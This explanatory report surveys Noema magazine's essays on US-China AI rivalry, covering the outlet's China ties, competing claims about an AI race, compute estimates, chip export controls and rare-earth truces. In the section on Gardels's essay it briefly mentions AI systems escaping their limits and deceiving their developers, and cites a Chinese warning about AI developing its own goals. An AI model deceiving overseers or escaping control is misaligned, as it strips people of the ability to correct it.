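# Noema magazine on US-China AI rivalry: the race, decoupling and cooperation

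## What is Noema, and who writes in it about the United States, China and AI?

Noema is an online and print magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. It runs long essays, interviews and short editorials on philosophy, climate, capitalism, democracy and technology. Since 2023, a small group of its writers has written about the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, asking whether the two countries are in a race, whether either could separate its technology from the other's, and whether they could govern AI together. Their articles are signed opinion and reporting, and the writers disagree, so it helps to know who they are and who pays for the magazine.

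It began in 2014 as The WorldPost, which the institute ran first with HuffPost and later with The Washington Post. In 2020 the institute renamed it Noema, a Greek word for thinking or for the object of a thought, and added a print edition. Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief, presented the seventh and latest print issue in August 2026 in *Introducing Noema Issue VII*. Only a small part of what Noema publishes is about the rivalry with China. Most of the prizes it lists went to science, environmental and cultural pieces.

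Outside contributors and staff writers supply Noema's long essays, while Gardels writes the short editorials and conducts some of the interviews. Noema's *Nathan Gardels* page lists fifteen pieces between July 24 and November 6, 2026, about one a week. Some of his editorials introduce a longer essay from the same week, so a reader can encounter the same idea in both the essay and Gardels's commentary on it. His 2025 editorial on trade with China runs to about 600 words and contains no figures. Noema's 2023 essay on AI rules is more than three times as long and draws on interviews and policy documents. An editorial of about 600 words has room for a thesis and an example, but hardly any for objections.

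### The owner and its ties to China

Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute with the investor Nicolas Berggruen in 2010 and is still a senior adviser there. Because he co-founded the publisher of the magazine he edits, Noema can't separate owner from editor in the way newspapers try to. The institute had a $1 billion endowment in 2024, so Noema presumably has little need to please subscribers or advertisers.

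The Berggruen Institute has worked in China almost from the start. In June 2018 it committed $25.5 million, more than its entire spending in 2022, to a research center on the campus of Peking University, with AI and gene editing among its themes (Berggruen Institute, 2018). The same announcement mentions academic partners at Tsinghua and Fudan universities and a conference series, Understanding China, organized by a Chinese institute under the Party theorist Zheng Bijian. The 21st Century Council, a group of former heads of state, executives and intellectuals that the Berggruen Institute set up in 2011, has held conferences with Xi Jinping and senior officials. Gardels used to be a member of the council. The China center moved to a permanent home at Peking University in March 2025 and has a project on the "Metaphysics of AI" (Berggruen Institute, 2025).

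The editors write that they "do not promote any particular set of national, economic or partisan interests", and the $25.5 million went from Los Angeles to Beijing. Still, an institute with a building on a Chinese campus has an interest in the two countries continuing to talk, and essays that recommend dialogue fit that interest. But these ties are a poor guide to what any one writer will argue. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) credits Beijing with a firmer grip on the technology, but his description of the Communist Party is unflattering: its power is "nearly impossible ever to lose", and it will accept AI only on its own ideological terms.

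The institute also has connections on the American side, which people mention less. Berggruen has recruited technology executives as its supporters and advisers, including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt also gave one of the main Noema interviews on AI and China. A month after it appeared, the institute's production arm hosted him at a private discussion of AI in filmmaking.

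### The terms of the argument

The "AI race" these essays argue about is the view that the United States and China are competing to reach more capable AI first, and that the winner will keep a lasting advantage. In many versions the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the policy that follows from this view as going as fast as possible at home and denying China as much technology as possible. Graylin thinks Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares the attitude behind it to the space race and the nuclear buildup.

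Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. The American rules at the center of this dispute date from October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and supercomputers, citing national security. Phenomenal World's *Strategic Interdependence* (2024) explains that anyone who wants to send goods under the department's jurisdiction to a company on its Entity List must first apply for a license.

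Developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train and run AI models, and one American company, Nvidia, has more than 85 percent of the market for them. The same chips can be used in weapons. A government that can restrict where Nvidia sells therefore has leverage over other countries' AI programs and, to some extent, their armed forces.

China's counterpart is rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, vehicles and weapons. China extracts 60 to 70 percent of the world's supply, according to FEE's *The Chips-for-Rare-Earths Truce* (2025), and refines about 90 percent. Beijing's leverage comes from refining, because manufacturers have little use for unprocessed ore. Buyers also cannot easily shop around. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts rare earths with oil, which has transparent spot markets. Rare earths differ chemically from one another and trade in small volumes.

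Decoupling means deliberately separating two countries' technology, supply chains and research. Its opposite is interdependence, where each country needs goods or technology from the other. The United States and the Soviet Union had little to decouple during the Cold War because their economies were already separate. China, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, built its industry through the American-led economic system and is still deeply linked to it, so the two rivals compete within supply chains that they share. Decoupling now would mean taking apart economic links that already work, which would hurt both sides.

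### The writers

Four people account for the seven main texts, and Gardels wrote three of them.

Gardels has long and unusually personal experience of China. He spent four years as an economic adviser to Jerry Brown, the governor of California, and his brief included the Pacific Basin. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Nathan Gardels* page, he then did policy research between 1983 and 1985 at institutes in several capitals, including Moscow and Beijing. In *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, Gardels (2026) recalls first visiting Shenzhen with Brown in 1986, at the invitation of Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's present leader. Their hosts showed them a "tech hub" that turned out to be a nearly empty warehouse of dusty, unplugged desktop computers. On the same trip they also met Hu Qili, the Party's ideology chief, in the leaders' compound in Beijing.

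Few American editors can tell stories like these, and the stories partly explain Gardels's confidence when he writes about the Party. But they are forty years old, and having known the reformers of the 1980s is weak evidence about what the present leadership intends to do with AI.

Gardels wrote his other main text, *Stubborn Interdependence*, in 2025, about a week after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China and Beijing eased its restrictions on rare earth exports.

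Jacob Dreyer, an editor and contributing writer for Noema, lives in Shanghai and is the only one of the four who works from China. Noema's *Jacob Dreyer* page lists fourteen pieces from September 2021 to March 2026, mostly on China's climate policy, aging population, restless young people and economic model. Only the last, *After The AI Revolution*, has a one-line summary that mentions AI by name. Dreyer comes to the subject as an observer of Chinese society rather than from computer science or arms control. The essay *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (2026) opens with oracle bones and the origins of Chinese script.

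A writer living in Shanghai has more reason to be careful about offending the Chinese authorities than one in Los Angeles, but Dreyer's record doesn't look timid. One summary, from March 2023, accuses China of "deceptively using the language of Marxism" to disguise a risky economic transformation.

Miranda Gabbott is a writer in Barcelona who studied art history at Cambridge. *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* is the closest of the seven to conventional reporting. It quotes academics on the record and draws on policy documents from several governments. The essay dates from the second half of 2023, after the United Nations Security Council's first meeting on AI that July.

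Schmidt is the best known of the four and the only one to have run a large technology company. He had also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. His interview, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, is the only entry on Noema's *Eric Schmidt* page. Months earlier, Gabbott had singled him out as a highly influential promoter of the race view and added that Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in companies that won multimillion-dollar federal contracts. Noema published this criticism of his position and financial interests before interviewing him, which suggests some editorial independence from the institute's circle of advisers.

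| Date | Author | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | Gabbott | *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* | Can rival countries agree on rules for AI? |
| May 21, 2024 | Eric Schmidt, in an interview with Noema | *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance* | Where is AI heading, when should people "pull the plug", and how should America cope with China? |
| 2025 | Gardels | *Stubborn Interdependence* | Can the two powers do without each other's chips and minerals? |
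| March 10, 2026 | Dreyer | *After The AI Revolution* | What will AI reveal about the differences between the two societies? |
| September 10, 2026 | Dreyer | *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* | Why do the Chinese seem more optimistic about AI than the Americans? |
| September 22, 2026 | Gardels | *Why China Will Rule AI* | Which political system is better able to control powerful AI? |
| November 20, 2026 | Gardels | *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta* | Have spheres of influence replaced a world order based on rules? |

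A sphere of influence, in the last row, is a region where one great power is dominant and the others accept this. The summit was the November 2026 meeting of Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen.

The table leaves out some shorter pieces. In one, *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels discusses the Chinese practice of releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He relies on the concerns of Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu.

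### Chinese voices

None of the four is Chinese. A search for Noema essays on AI under a Chinese author's own byline found only one, Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, though there may be others. That essay is barely about the rivalry.

Bing Song writes from Beijing, where she directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center. According to the institute's *Bing Song* page, she is also a senior vice president there and spent more than a decade as an executive at Goldman Sachs China. Her essay grew out of the center's seminars with Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist scholars and a 2021 book she edited. Song gives three reasons from the classical traditions for why AI has caused less panic in China than in the West: they do not put human beings at the top of the universe, they treat constant change as normal, and they look for the source of trouble in people's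 own conduct. Many of the philosophers also doubted that machines would ever exceed human intelligence, though that was easier to doubt in 2021 than it is now.

Song's first sentence mentions China's ambition to lead in AI, and near the end she calls on humanity to give up its "zero-sum competition mentality". She doesn't discuss chips, export controls or who is ahead. Elsewhere, she has written about how tensions between the two countries distort the way Americans and Chinese see each other. Song, an officer of the magazine's publisher, has the only Chinese byline on AI in Noema, and her article is about philosophy.

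Other Chinese thinkers appear in articles written by other people. The philosopher Yuk Hui, author of a book on the question of technology in China, answers Gardels's questions in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*. Gabbott bases her essay on a paper about cooperation in AI ethics by five researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, including Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. She interviewed Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, of the Cambridge group, but none of the Chinese co-authors. Her other interviewee, Sarah Bosscha, compares European and Chinese law. Yi Zeng is apparently the Zeng Yi who contributed a chapter to Song's book, so the pool of Chinese experts around the magazine may be smaller than it looks. Gabbott also quotes published writing by the former diplomat Fu Ying.

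Gardels also quotes a serving official at length. The passages come from an article in the Chinese media by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on the threats that AI poses to China. They are useful primary material, but they give a minister's public position, which Chen wrote for a Chinese audience and not for Noema.

No Chinese engineer, company founder or policy scholar makes a case about the rivalry under their own name in the seven texts. The texts' accounts of what China wants come from foreigners, some of them very well informed, or from translated official prose. Gabbott warns that English-speaking scholars and politicians depend almost entirely on translations of Chinese policy documents, and that subtleties get lost. For example, in the English version of Chen's passage that Gardels prints, the minister counts 140 trillion "word meta-calls" a day to AI products in China.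 "Word meta-calls" is almost certainly a literal rendering of the Chinese term for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

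## Are the United States and China in an AI race, and who is expected to lead?

In late 2026 American companies have better AI models than Chinese companies and several times as much computing power. But the two countries are in a race only if they want the same thing and whichever gets it first can keep it. Noema's writers disagree on both points, and also on what it means to lead. Schmidt meant having more capable models, while Gardels, who expects China to lead, meant being able to keep AI under control.

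### Schmidt's two years

In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, in May 2024, Schmidt told Gardels that China was "about two years behind" the United States. At least four big Chinese technology companies were trying to train large models, but they had less money to spend, for reasons Schmidt said he did not fully understand, and American export controls kept them from getting the best chips. Schmidt compared the controls to a tax that would delay China without stopping it, because a developer can do the same work with a larger number of slower chips. On a recent visit, he also noticed that nearly all the Chinese work started from open models released in the West.

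Schmidt also saw a political handicap. A chatbot can produce text that the censors forbid, and it isn't obvious whether to punish the user, the developer or the computer. He therefore expected the Party to restrict generative AI heavily. This prediction failed. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, according to an article by the security minister Chen Yixin that Gardels quotes. The Party still censors these products, and Chinese regulations require AI to uphold "core socialist values", as the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) points out.

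Schmidt had a reputation for promoting the view that the United States and China are in an AI race, but he did not claim in this interview that the leader would stay ahead. He described a future in which both countries end up with a few extremely powerful computers that can invent things on their own, kept on army bases behind barbed wire.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher whom Gabbott interviewed in 2023, doubted that China was the real competitor. "If there is a race," he said, "it's between U.S. tech companies." He thought many technologists deliberately exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify releasing software quickly and skimping on safety checks.

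Gabbott supports this with examples of people who had something to gain. Schmidt's venture capital firm had backed federal contractors. Mark Zuckerberg testified in the Senate in 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and warned that certain privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2022 an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race" in AI to argue against federal privacy guidelines.

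Later reporting strengthens this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contrasts Zuckerberg's warning with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, a stunt meant to charm the Chinese government. Defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

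Gabbott also blames an English translation of the Chinese government's 2017 plan for developing AI, in which China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Western commentators mostly took this as a bid for domination. Schmidt told a summit that year that the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that their government had said so. According to the former diplomat Fu Ying, China meant only to become a global center of innovation, not "the" only one.

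Chinese has no articles, so the translator had to add "the", and the original adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major". Fu Ying's reading is fair, although as a former diplomat she has reason to prefer the milder version. Schmidt went beyond even the stronger translation, since a country can be the main center of innovation without dominating the industry. Even on the milder reading, becoming one of the world's major centers of AI within thirteen years was an ambitious goal.

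All this is good evidence that American companies profit from talk of a race, but weak evidence that the talk is false. Zuckerberg may have been both self-serving and right about facial recognition. Schmidt's own estimate supports ÓhÉigeartaigh's claim better. If the best Chinese laboratories were two years behind, the competitor most likely to overtake an American laboratory in the next few months was another American laboratory.

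### Dreyer's prism

In *After The AI Revolution*, Dreyer compares the two countries' technology to beams of light that converge on a prism, the arrival of AGI, and then separate. For now they are growing more alike. They rely on the same science, China has taken on some capitalist traits, and the American state uses technology in more authoritarian ways. After AGI, Dreyer expects American AI to still be used to search for new knowledge, under a dominant private sector and patchy regulation, while Chinese AI is used to manage everyday life and provide a basic standard of living for everyone. Dreyer therefore thinks it is "not quite accurate" to say that the two are in direct competition.

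For China, Dreyer starts from *Invisible China*, in which the American economist Scott Rozelle describes hundreds of millions of people whom the country's growth has left behind. Villages have few doctors, so AI would make the diagnoses and local people would do the nursing. Schools are short of teachers, so AI tutors would teach the children, and older people with little schooling would keep the buildings clean. Software could detect language delays in small children, and small farmers would get soil sensors, drone images and weather forecasts.

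Dreyer says the Chinese state has self-interested reasons for this. It regards its population as its basic form of capital, and it fears the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich. It could also export the resulting products to poorer countries, and it wants to see everyone through "the cameras on every street".

But these are plans and possibilities, and Dreyer gives no figures from a clinic, school or farm that already works this way. Dreyer offers even less evidence for the claims about national character. Dreyer says Americans explore for the sake of exploring, citing the history of English-speaking explorers and the puzzlement of Chinese acquaintances. Dreyer also writes that "America is a society where the brilliant thrive and the average suffer" and that China is the reverse. It is hard to see how the average person thrives in China if the country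 also has hundreds of millions of villagers in a "culture of poverty".

China's own plans don't fit the contrast very well either. Dreyer cites the "AI Plus" program for its work on rural poverty, but the first of its six main domains is science and technology, including AI-assisted discovery and automated research (Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chinese laboratories also have frontier ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post, collects their recent statements about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". The blogger also has the impression that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which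 gives Dreyer some support.

Other writers explain China's emphasis on practical uses without appealing to character. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities, while Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, attributes it to a long history of using science to develop the country and build the state. If a chip shortage keeps Chinese developers focused on cheap and useful products, then with more chips they should pursue the frontier as eagerly as American developers do, whereas if the cause is civilizational, more chips should change little. The stated goals of Zhipu and Tencent fit the first prediction better.

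The weaker claim, that the two governments have different priorities, is more plausible, and experts on the subject share it. According to *America and China have different attitudes about and approaches to AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2026 that the countries' goals differed so much that it was hard to speak of a race.

### Why Gardels thinks China will rule AI

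Gardels's title, *Why China Will Rule AI*, sounds like a forecast that China will build the best models, but "rule" here means govern.

Gardels begins with Moisés Naím's 2013 book *The End of Power*, in which Naím wrote that power had become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose. Gardels thinks this is true of the West but not of China. In an open society, he argues, many people can object to what AI companies do, but nobody has the power to decide. Scientists' warnings and papal encyclicals have no effect, the public is confused, and legislators are slow. When the heads of AI companies ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to shut out smaller competitors, and the president dismisses the danger as a "hoax". No institution can therefore impose control on AI systems that have shown they can escape their limits, and Gardels hopes at most that the companies will slow down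 voluntarily. He expects China's Communist Party to keep control by defining a well-behaved AI as one that is loyal to the Party and stopping any machine that threatens its rule.

Gardels's main evidence is the article by Chen, which appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, counts six risks in it. Gardels names political and ideological subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and military conflict. Most of these are things people do with AI. A government may be very good at suppressing rumors and catching spies and still have no method for controlling a machine more intelligent than its engineers. Gardels shows that the Party wants control and would face little opposition in seeking it, but the Party's authority doesn't solve the technical problem of an AI that can deceive its developers.

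Chen, the minister, doesn't seem to share Gardels's view that Beijing has already taken "the reins firmly in hand". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, which would hardly be necessary if Beijing already had firm control. The article adds that technology is outpacing existing laws.

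The official line has also changed since the essay came out. In September Gardels wrote that Chinese propaganda called Western warnings about loss of control "fear-mongering". In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The warning supports Gardels's belief that the Party will take the threat seriously. But *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and the Party could just as easily order companies to speed up as to stop.

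### Are the Chinese more optimistic, and why?

In *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, Dreyer looks for the source of Chinese optimism in the written language. Dreyer argues that AI resembles the invention of writing more than that of fire or electricity, because writing both freed thought and constrained it. A script may therefore give its users habits of mind that they don't notice. Chinese writing began about 3,500 years ago on oracle bones, which diviners heated until they cracked to read an answer from the gods. The character 文, now the root word for writing and culture, originally meant "interlocking patterns", and Dreyer sees Chinese civilization as a map of such patterns, with each person part of a larger network. Digital networks fit easily into this way of thinking, and the neural network is its "ultimate realization".

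This explanation of public opinion rests on little more than the word "network". Developers in both countries build the same kind of neural networks, which turn both Chinese and English into numbers.

The optimism does show up in surveys. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45 percent of Americans. Earlier editions of the Index took this comparison from the polling company Ipsos, which surveys people online and cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such a survey is most likely to miss people like the villagers in Dreyer's other essay. In those earlier editions, Indonesians, who write in the Latin alphabet, were nearly as positive as the Chinese, so an ancient script can't fully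 explain the optimism.

Recent history may explain more. Many Chinese lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and Asterisk suggests that among such people optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". Someone who hurries to learn AI for fear of losing a job will look like an enthusiast. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* makes a similar argument about the whole country. Chinese science fiction has long imagined China becoming a superpower through technology, and a documentary series on state television drew lessons, including industrialization, from the rise of nine great powers.

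People in China also have less freedom to complain. The authorities have silenced journalists, labor advocates and lawyers who challenge the harms of AI, and HRF warns against mistaking the lack of visible opposition for consensus. The 40-point difference between the two countries is too large to dismiss, but it probably reflects a mixture of hope, anxiety and caution that a survey question about benefits and harms can't separate.

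### Who is ahead in late 2026?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on November 12, 2026, gives American laboratories an "undisputed lead" of six to nine months. Graylin, with data up to April 2026, puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and considers Chinese video generators better than their American rivals. The pressure on Chinese developers has since grown. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output) could leave them up to nine months behind. All these estimates are much smaller than Schmidt's two years, though the gap may be widening again.

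The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's biggest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the site's cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore that the computers in its four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

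A 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a common standard for comparison, so the Horinger site is equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched widely for larger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

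Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap in new chips is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, though that figure excludes the chips Chinese companies get from other makers.

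China does best on measures of model usage. Graylin reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. They were cheap, and developers of AI agents wanted capable open models. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, this is a change from 2024, when Schmidt saw Chinese developers building on Western open models.

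### Does the leader stay ahead?

Graylin argues against the race view on the grounds that AI models are turning into commodities. In 2025 the favorite model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month, and the Chinese caught up while Washington was tightening its controls. A lead in that kind of market is valuable but doesn't last. Foreign Affairs adds that the competition has no single finish line because the two countries are on different paths.

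Some of the best support for the opposite view, that the two countries are in a race, comes from Parrack, who wants the United States to be able to slow down. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a country can turn computing power into labor. With more chips, it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which speeds up the development of the next models. It can also put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the military. The leader could then pull further ahead, as the race view assumes. Parrack considers several ways this advantage could fail. For example, export controls might break down, or China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. The second possibility resembles Gardels's worry about open societies, applied to hardware.

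Events so far support Graylin. If Schmidt was right in 2024 that the United States led by two years, it has since lost more than half of that lead. The trend may not hold once AI does most of the research, a goal that Zhipu's plans suggest Chinese companies share. But if computing power then decides the outcome, as Parrack expects, the United States could move more carefully, because a rival with a ninth of the chips is unlikely to overtake it during a short pause. Fear of China would then be a weaker excuse for the haste that worried ÓhÉigeartaigh.

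## Can the two countries separate their technology?

Neither country can do without the other's technology yet. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips to train their best models, and American manufacturers still depend on Chinese rare earths. Gardels argued in 2025 that this dependence would push the two governments toward trade and away from decoupling. They have kept trading, but under truces that last a year or less, and each is trying to reduce its dependence on the other.

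### What Gardels inferred from one exchange

Gardels bases *Stubborn Interdependence* on a single trade dispute between the US and China. Hoping to slow Chinese AI, Trump banned the sale to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had made weak enough to comply with earlier export controls. China cut off the supply of rare earths. Both sides relented in July 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the deal by saying, "They had things we wanted, and we have things they wanted."

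Gardels sees this as an example of Adam Smith's lesson that countries good at producing different things gain by trading them. Each government had tried to do without the other and found it too damaging. Gardels sees the same limit in Trump's trade deals with Japan and the European Union, and concludes that trade will need agreed rules, since a country that dictates the terms invites countermeasures. Gardels says only that the ties can't be undone in the short term, but expects trade to remain worthwhile once each country has "a proper measure of security, self-reliance and resilience".

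The exchange was more complicated than Gardels describes. Beijing announced its rare earth rules on April 4, 2025, two days after Trump's worldwide tariffs and five days before Washington told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license. Beijing imposed the rules in response to the tariffs, and the chips became part of a larger bargain. Beijing also only loosened its restrictions, though Gardels writes that it lifted them. Exporters still need a license for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

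Gardels contrasts the present with the Cold War, when the Western and Soviet economies were separate. The United States and China are fighting over how far to integrate, so he expects a different ending, in which neither defeats the other "in some summary way" and each changes the other.

The Cold War economies were not quite so separate. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of its record, finds that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The list of controlled goods also kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect. But the Soviet Union never had anything like China's present hold on Western supply chains, which is the part of the contrast that Gardels's argument depends on.

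### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Gardels says Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive in 2025, changed Trump's mind. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that matched the best Western ones, Huang argued that chip controls were only making China work faster to beat the United States. If China won without American technology, he said, Chinese models running on Chinese chips would dominate the rest of the world.

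Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made much the same case in the Taipei Times in August 2025. Zhang argues that the controls weakened American leverage by spurring China to build alternatives and speeding the rise of Huawei. She also argues that if China relied on American chips, it would have more to lose by withholding rare earths, so selling it chips would help protect the mineral supply.

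The economist George Magnus disagrees about the cause. In *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), he points out that China has wanted a leading chip industry since the 1990s and has spent more than $150 billion on it. He writes that American controls "simply underline decisions already taken".

Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, has provided a partial test of Huang's argument. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the Commerce Department wrote the conditions into its rules the next month. If Huang was right, Chinese companies should have bought it in bulk, but Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

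Beijing was now part of the obstacle. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials that month told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s, but each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

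So the United States gave China a chance to keep depending on American chips, and China limited how much it used that chance. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's and Zhang's arguments, though it doesn't prove Magnus right about the cause. By 2026 China had lived under American chip controls for more than three years, which gave its government good reason not to rely on American suppliers again. The controls may well have strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, as Huang says, even if lifting them can't weaken it.

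### Dependence as a weapon

The two governments could have reached the same truce in July 2025 without caring about Adam Smith's ideas, because each had discovered that the other could do it serious harm and needed time to reduce its exposure. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, offers the best support for this explanation.

Farrell and Abraham Newman study what they call weaponized interdependence. Global supply chains pass through a few points that are hard to avoid, and a government that controls one can use it to coerce others. In 2019 they warned that some targets would try to leave the network, some would turn it against the stronger country, and some would rebuild it to reduce their own weaknesses or increase other countries'. So the more a government uses its advantage, the faster the shared system breaks up.

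Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. The first Trump administration used it against Huawei, and the Biden administration extended it to Russia and then to advanced AI chips for China. In October 2025 China announced its own version, which required licenses for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, even when one foreign company sold them to another. American and European weapons makers would get no licenses. China also added five more rare earths to its control list. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called this a "global supply-chain power grab". Farrell saw it as a close copy of what the United States had been doing for years.

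Like Gardels, Farrell thinks the two countries can't separate, and calls severing their technological ties an "impossible task" in *Count the Costs of Cutting Technological Ties with China*. But Gardels expects dependence to lead to rules of fair exchange, while Farrell expects threats and dangerous mistakes, partly because the Trump administration has dismissed more than half the staff of the National Security Council, who would normally work out how China might retaliate.

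Farrell also thought China was unlikely to withdraw the October rules, and that the bureaucracy behind them would survive even if it did. Within weeks Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and Beijing paused the rules for a year. On November 9, 2026, a day before the pause ran out, the Commerce Ministry extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions expires on January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

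Farrell was wrong about the pause but apparently right about the machinery, since Beijing can restore the rules by letting the pause expire. If both governments were convinced that they gain from the trade, they would have little reason to renew the pause only two months at a time.

### What the summits of 2026 settled

Trump and Xi had a chance to reach a longer agreement in Beijing in May 2026. Trump approved sales of good but not top-of-the-line Nvidia chips, and China promised to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028. Trump did not get long-term access to rare earths, Feffer (2026) writes in *The New Cold War of Rocks vs. Chips*. The governments made multi-year commitments on soybeans and airplanes, but not on the goods that each fears losing. Still, Feffer thinks Trump has given up on decoupling the two economies, which supports Gardels's view.

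On November 16, the week of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It would also require licenses for data centers that want to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The department's aim, quoted in Ganglani (2026), *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, was to keep anyone from getting around the existing controls by using chips remotely in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi held hands and praised each other in Shenzhen that day but left the disputes over AI chips and export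 controls unresolved.

The rule could slow the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times).

### How soon could either country become independent?

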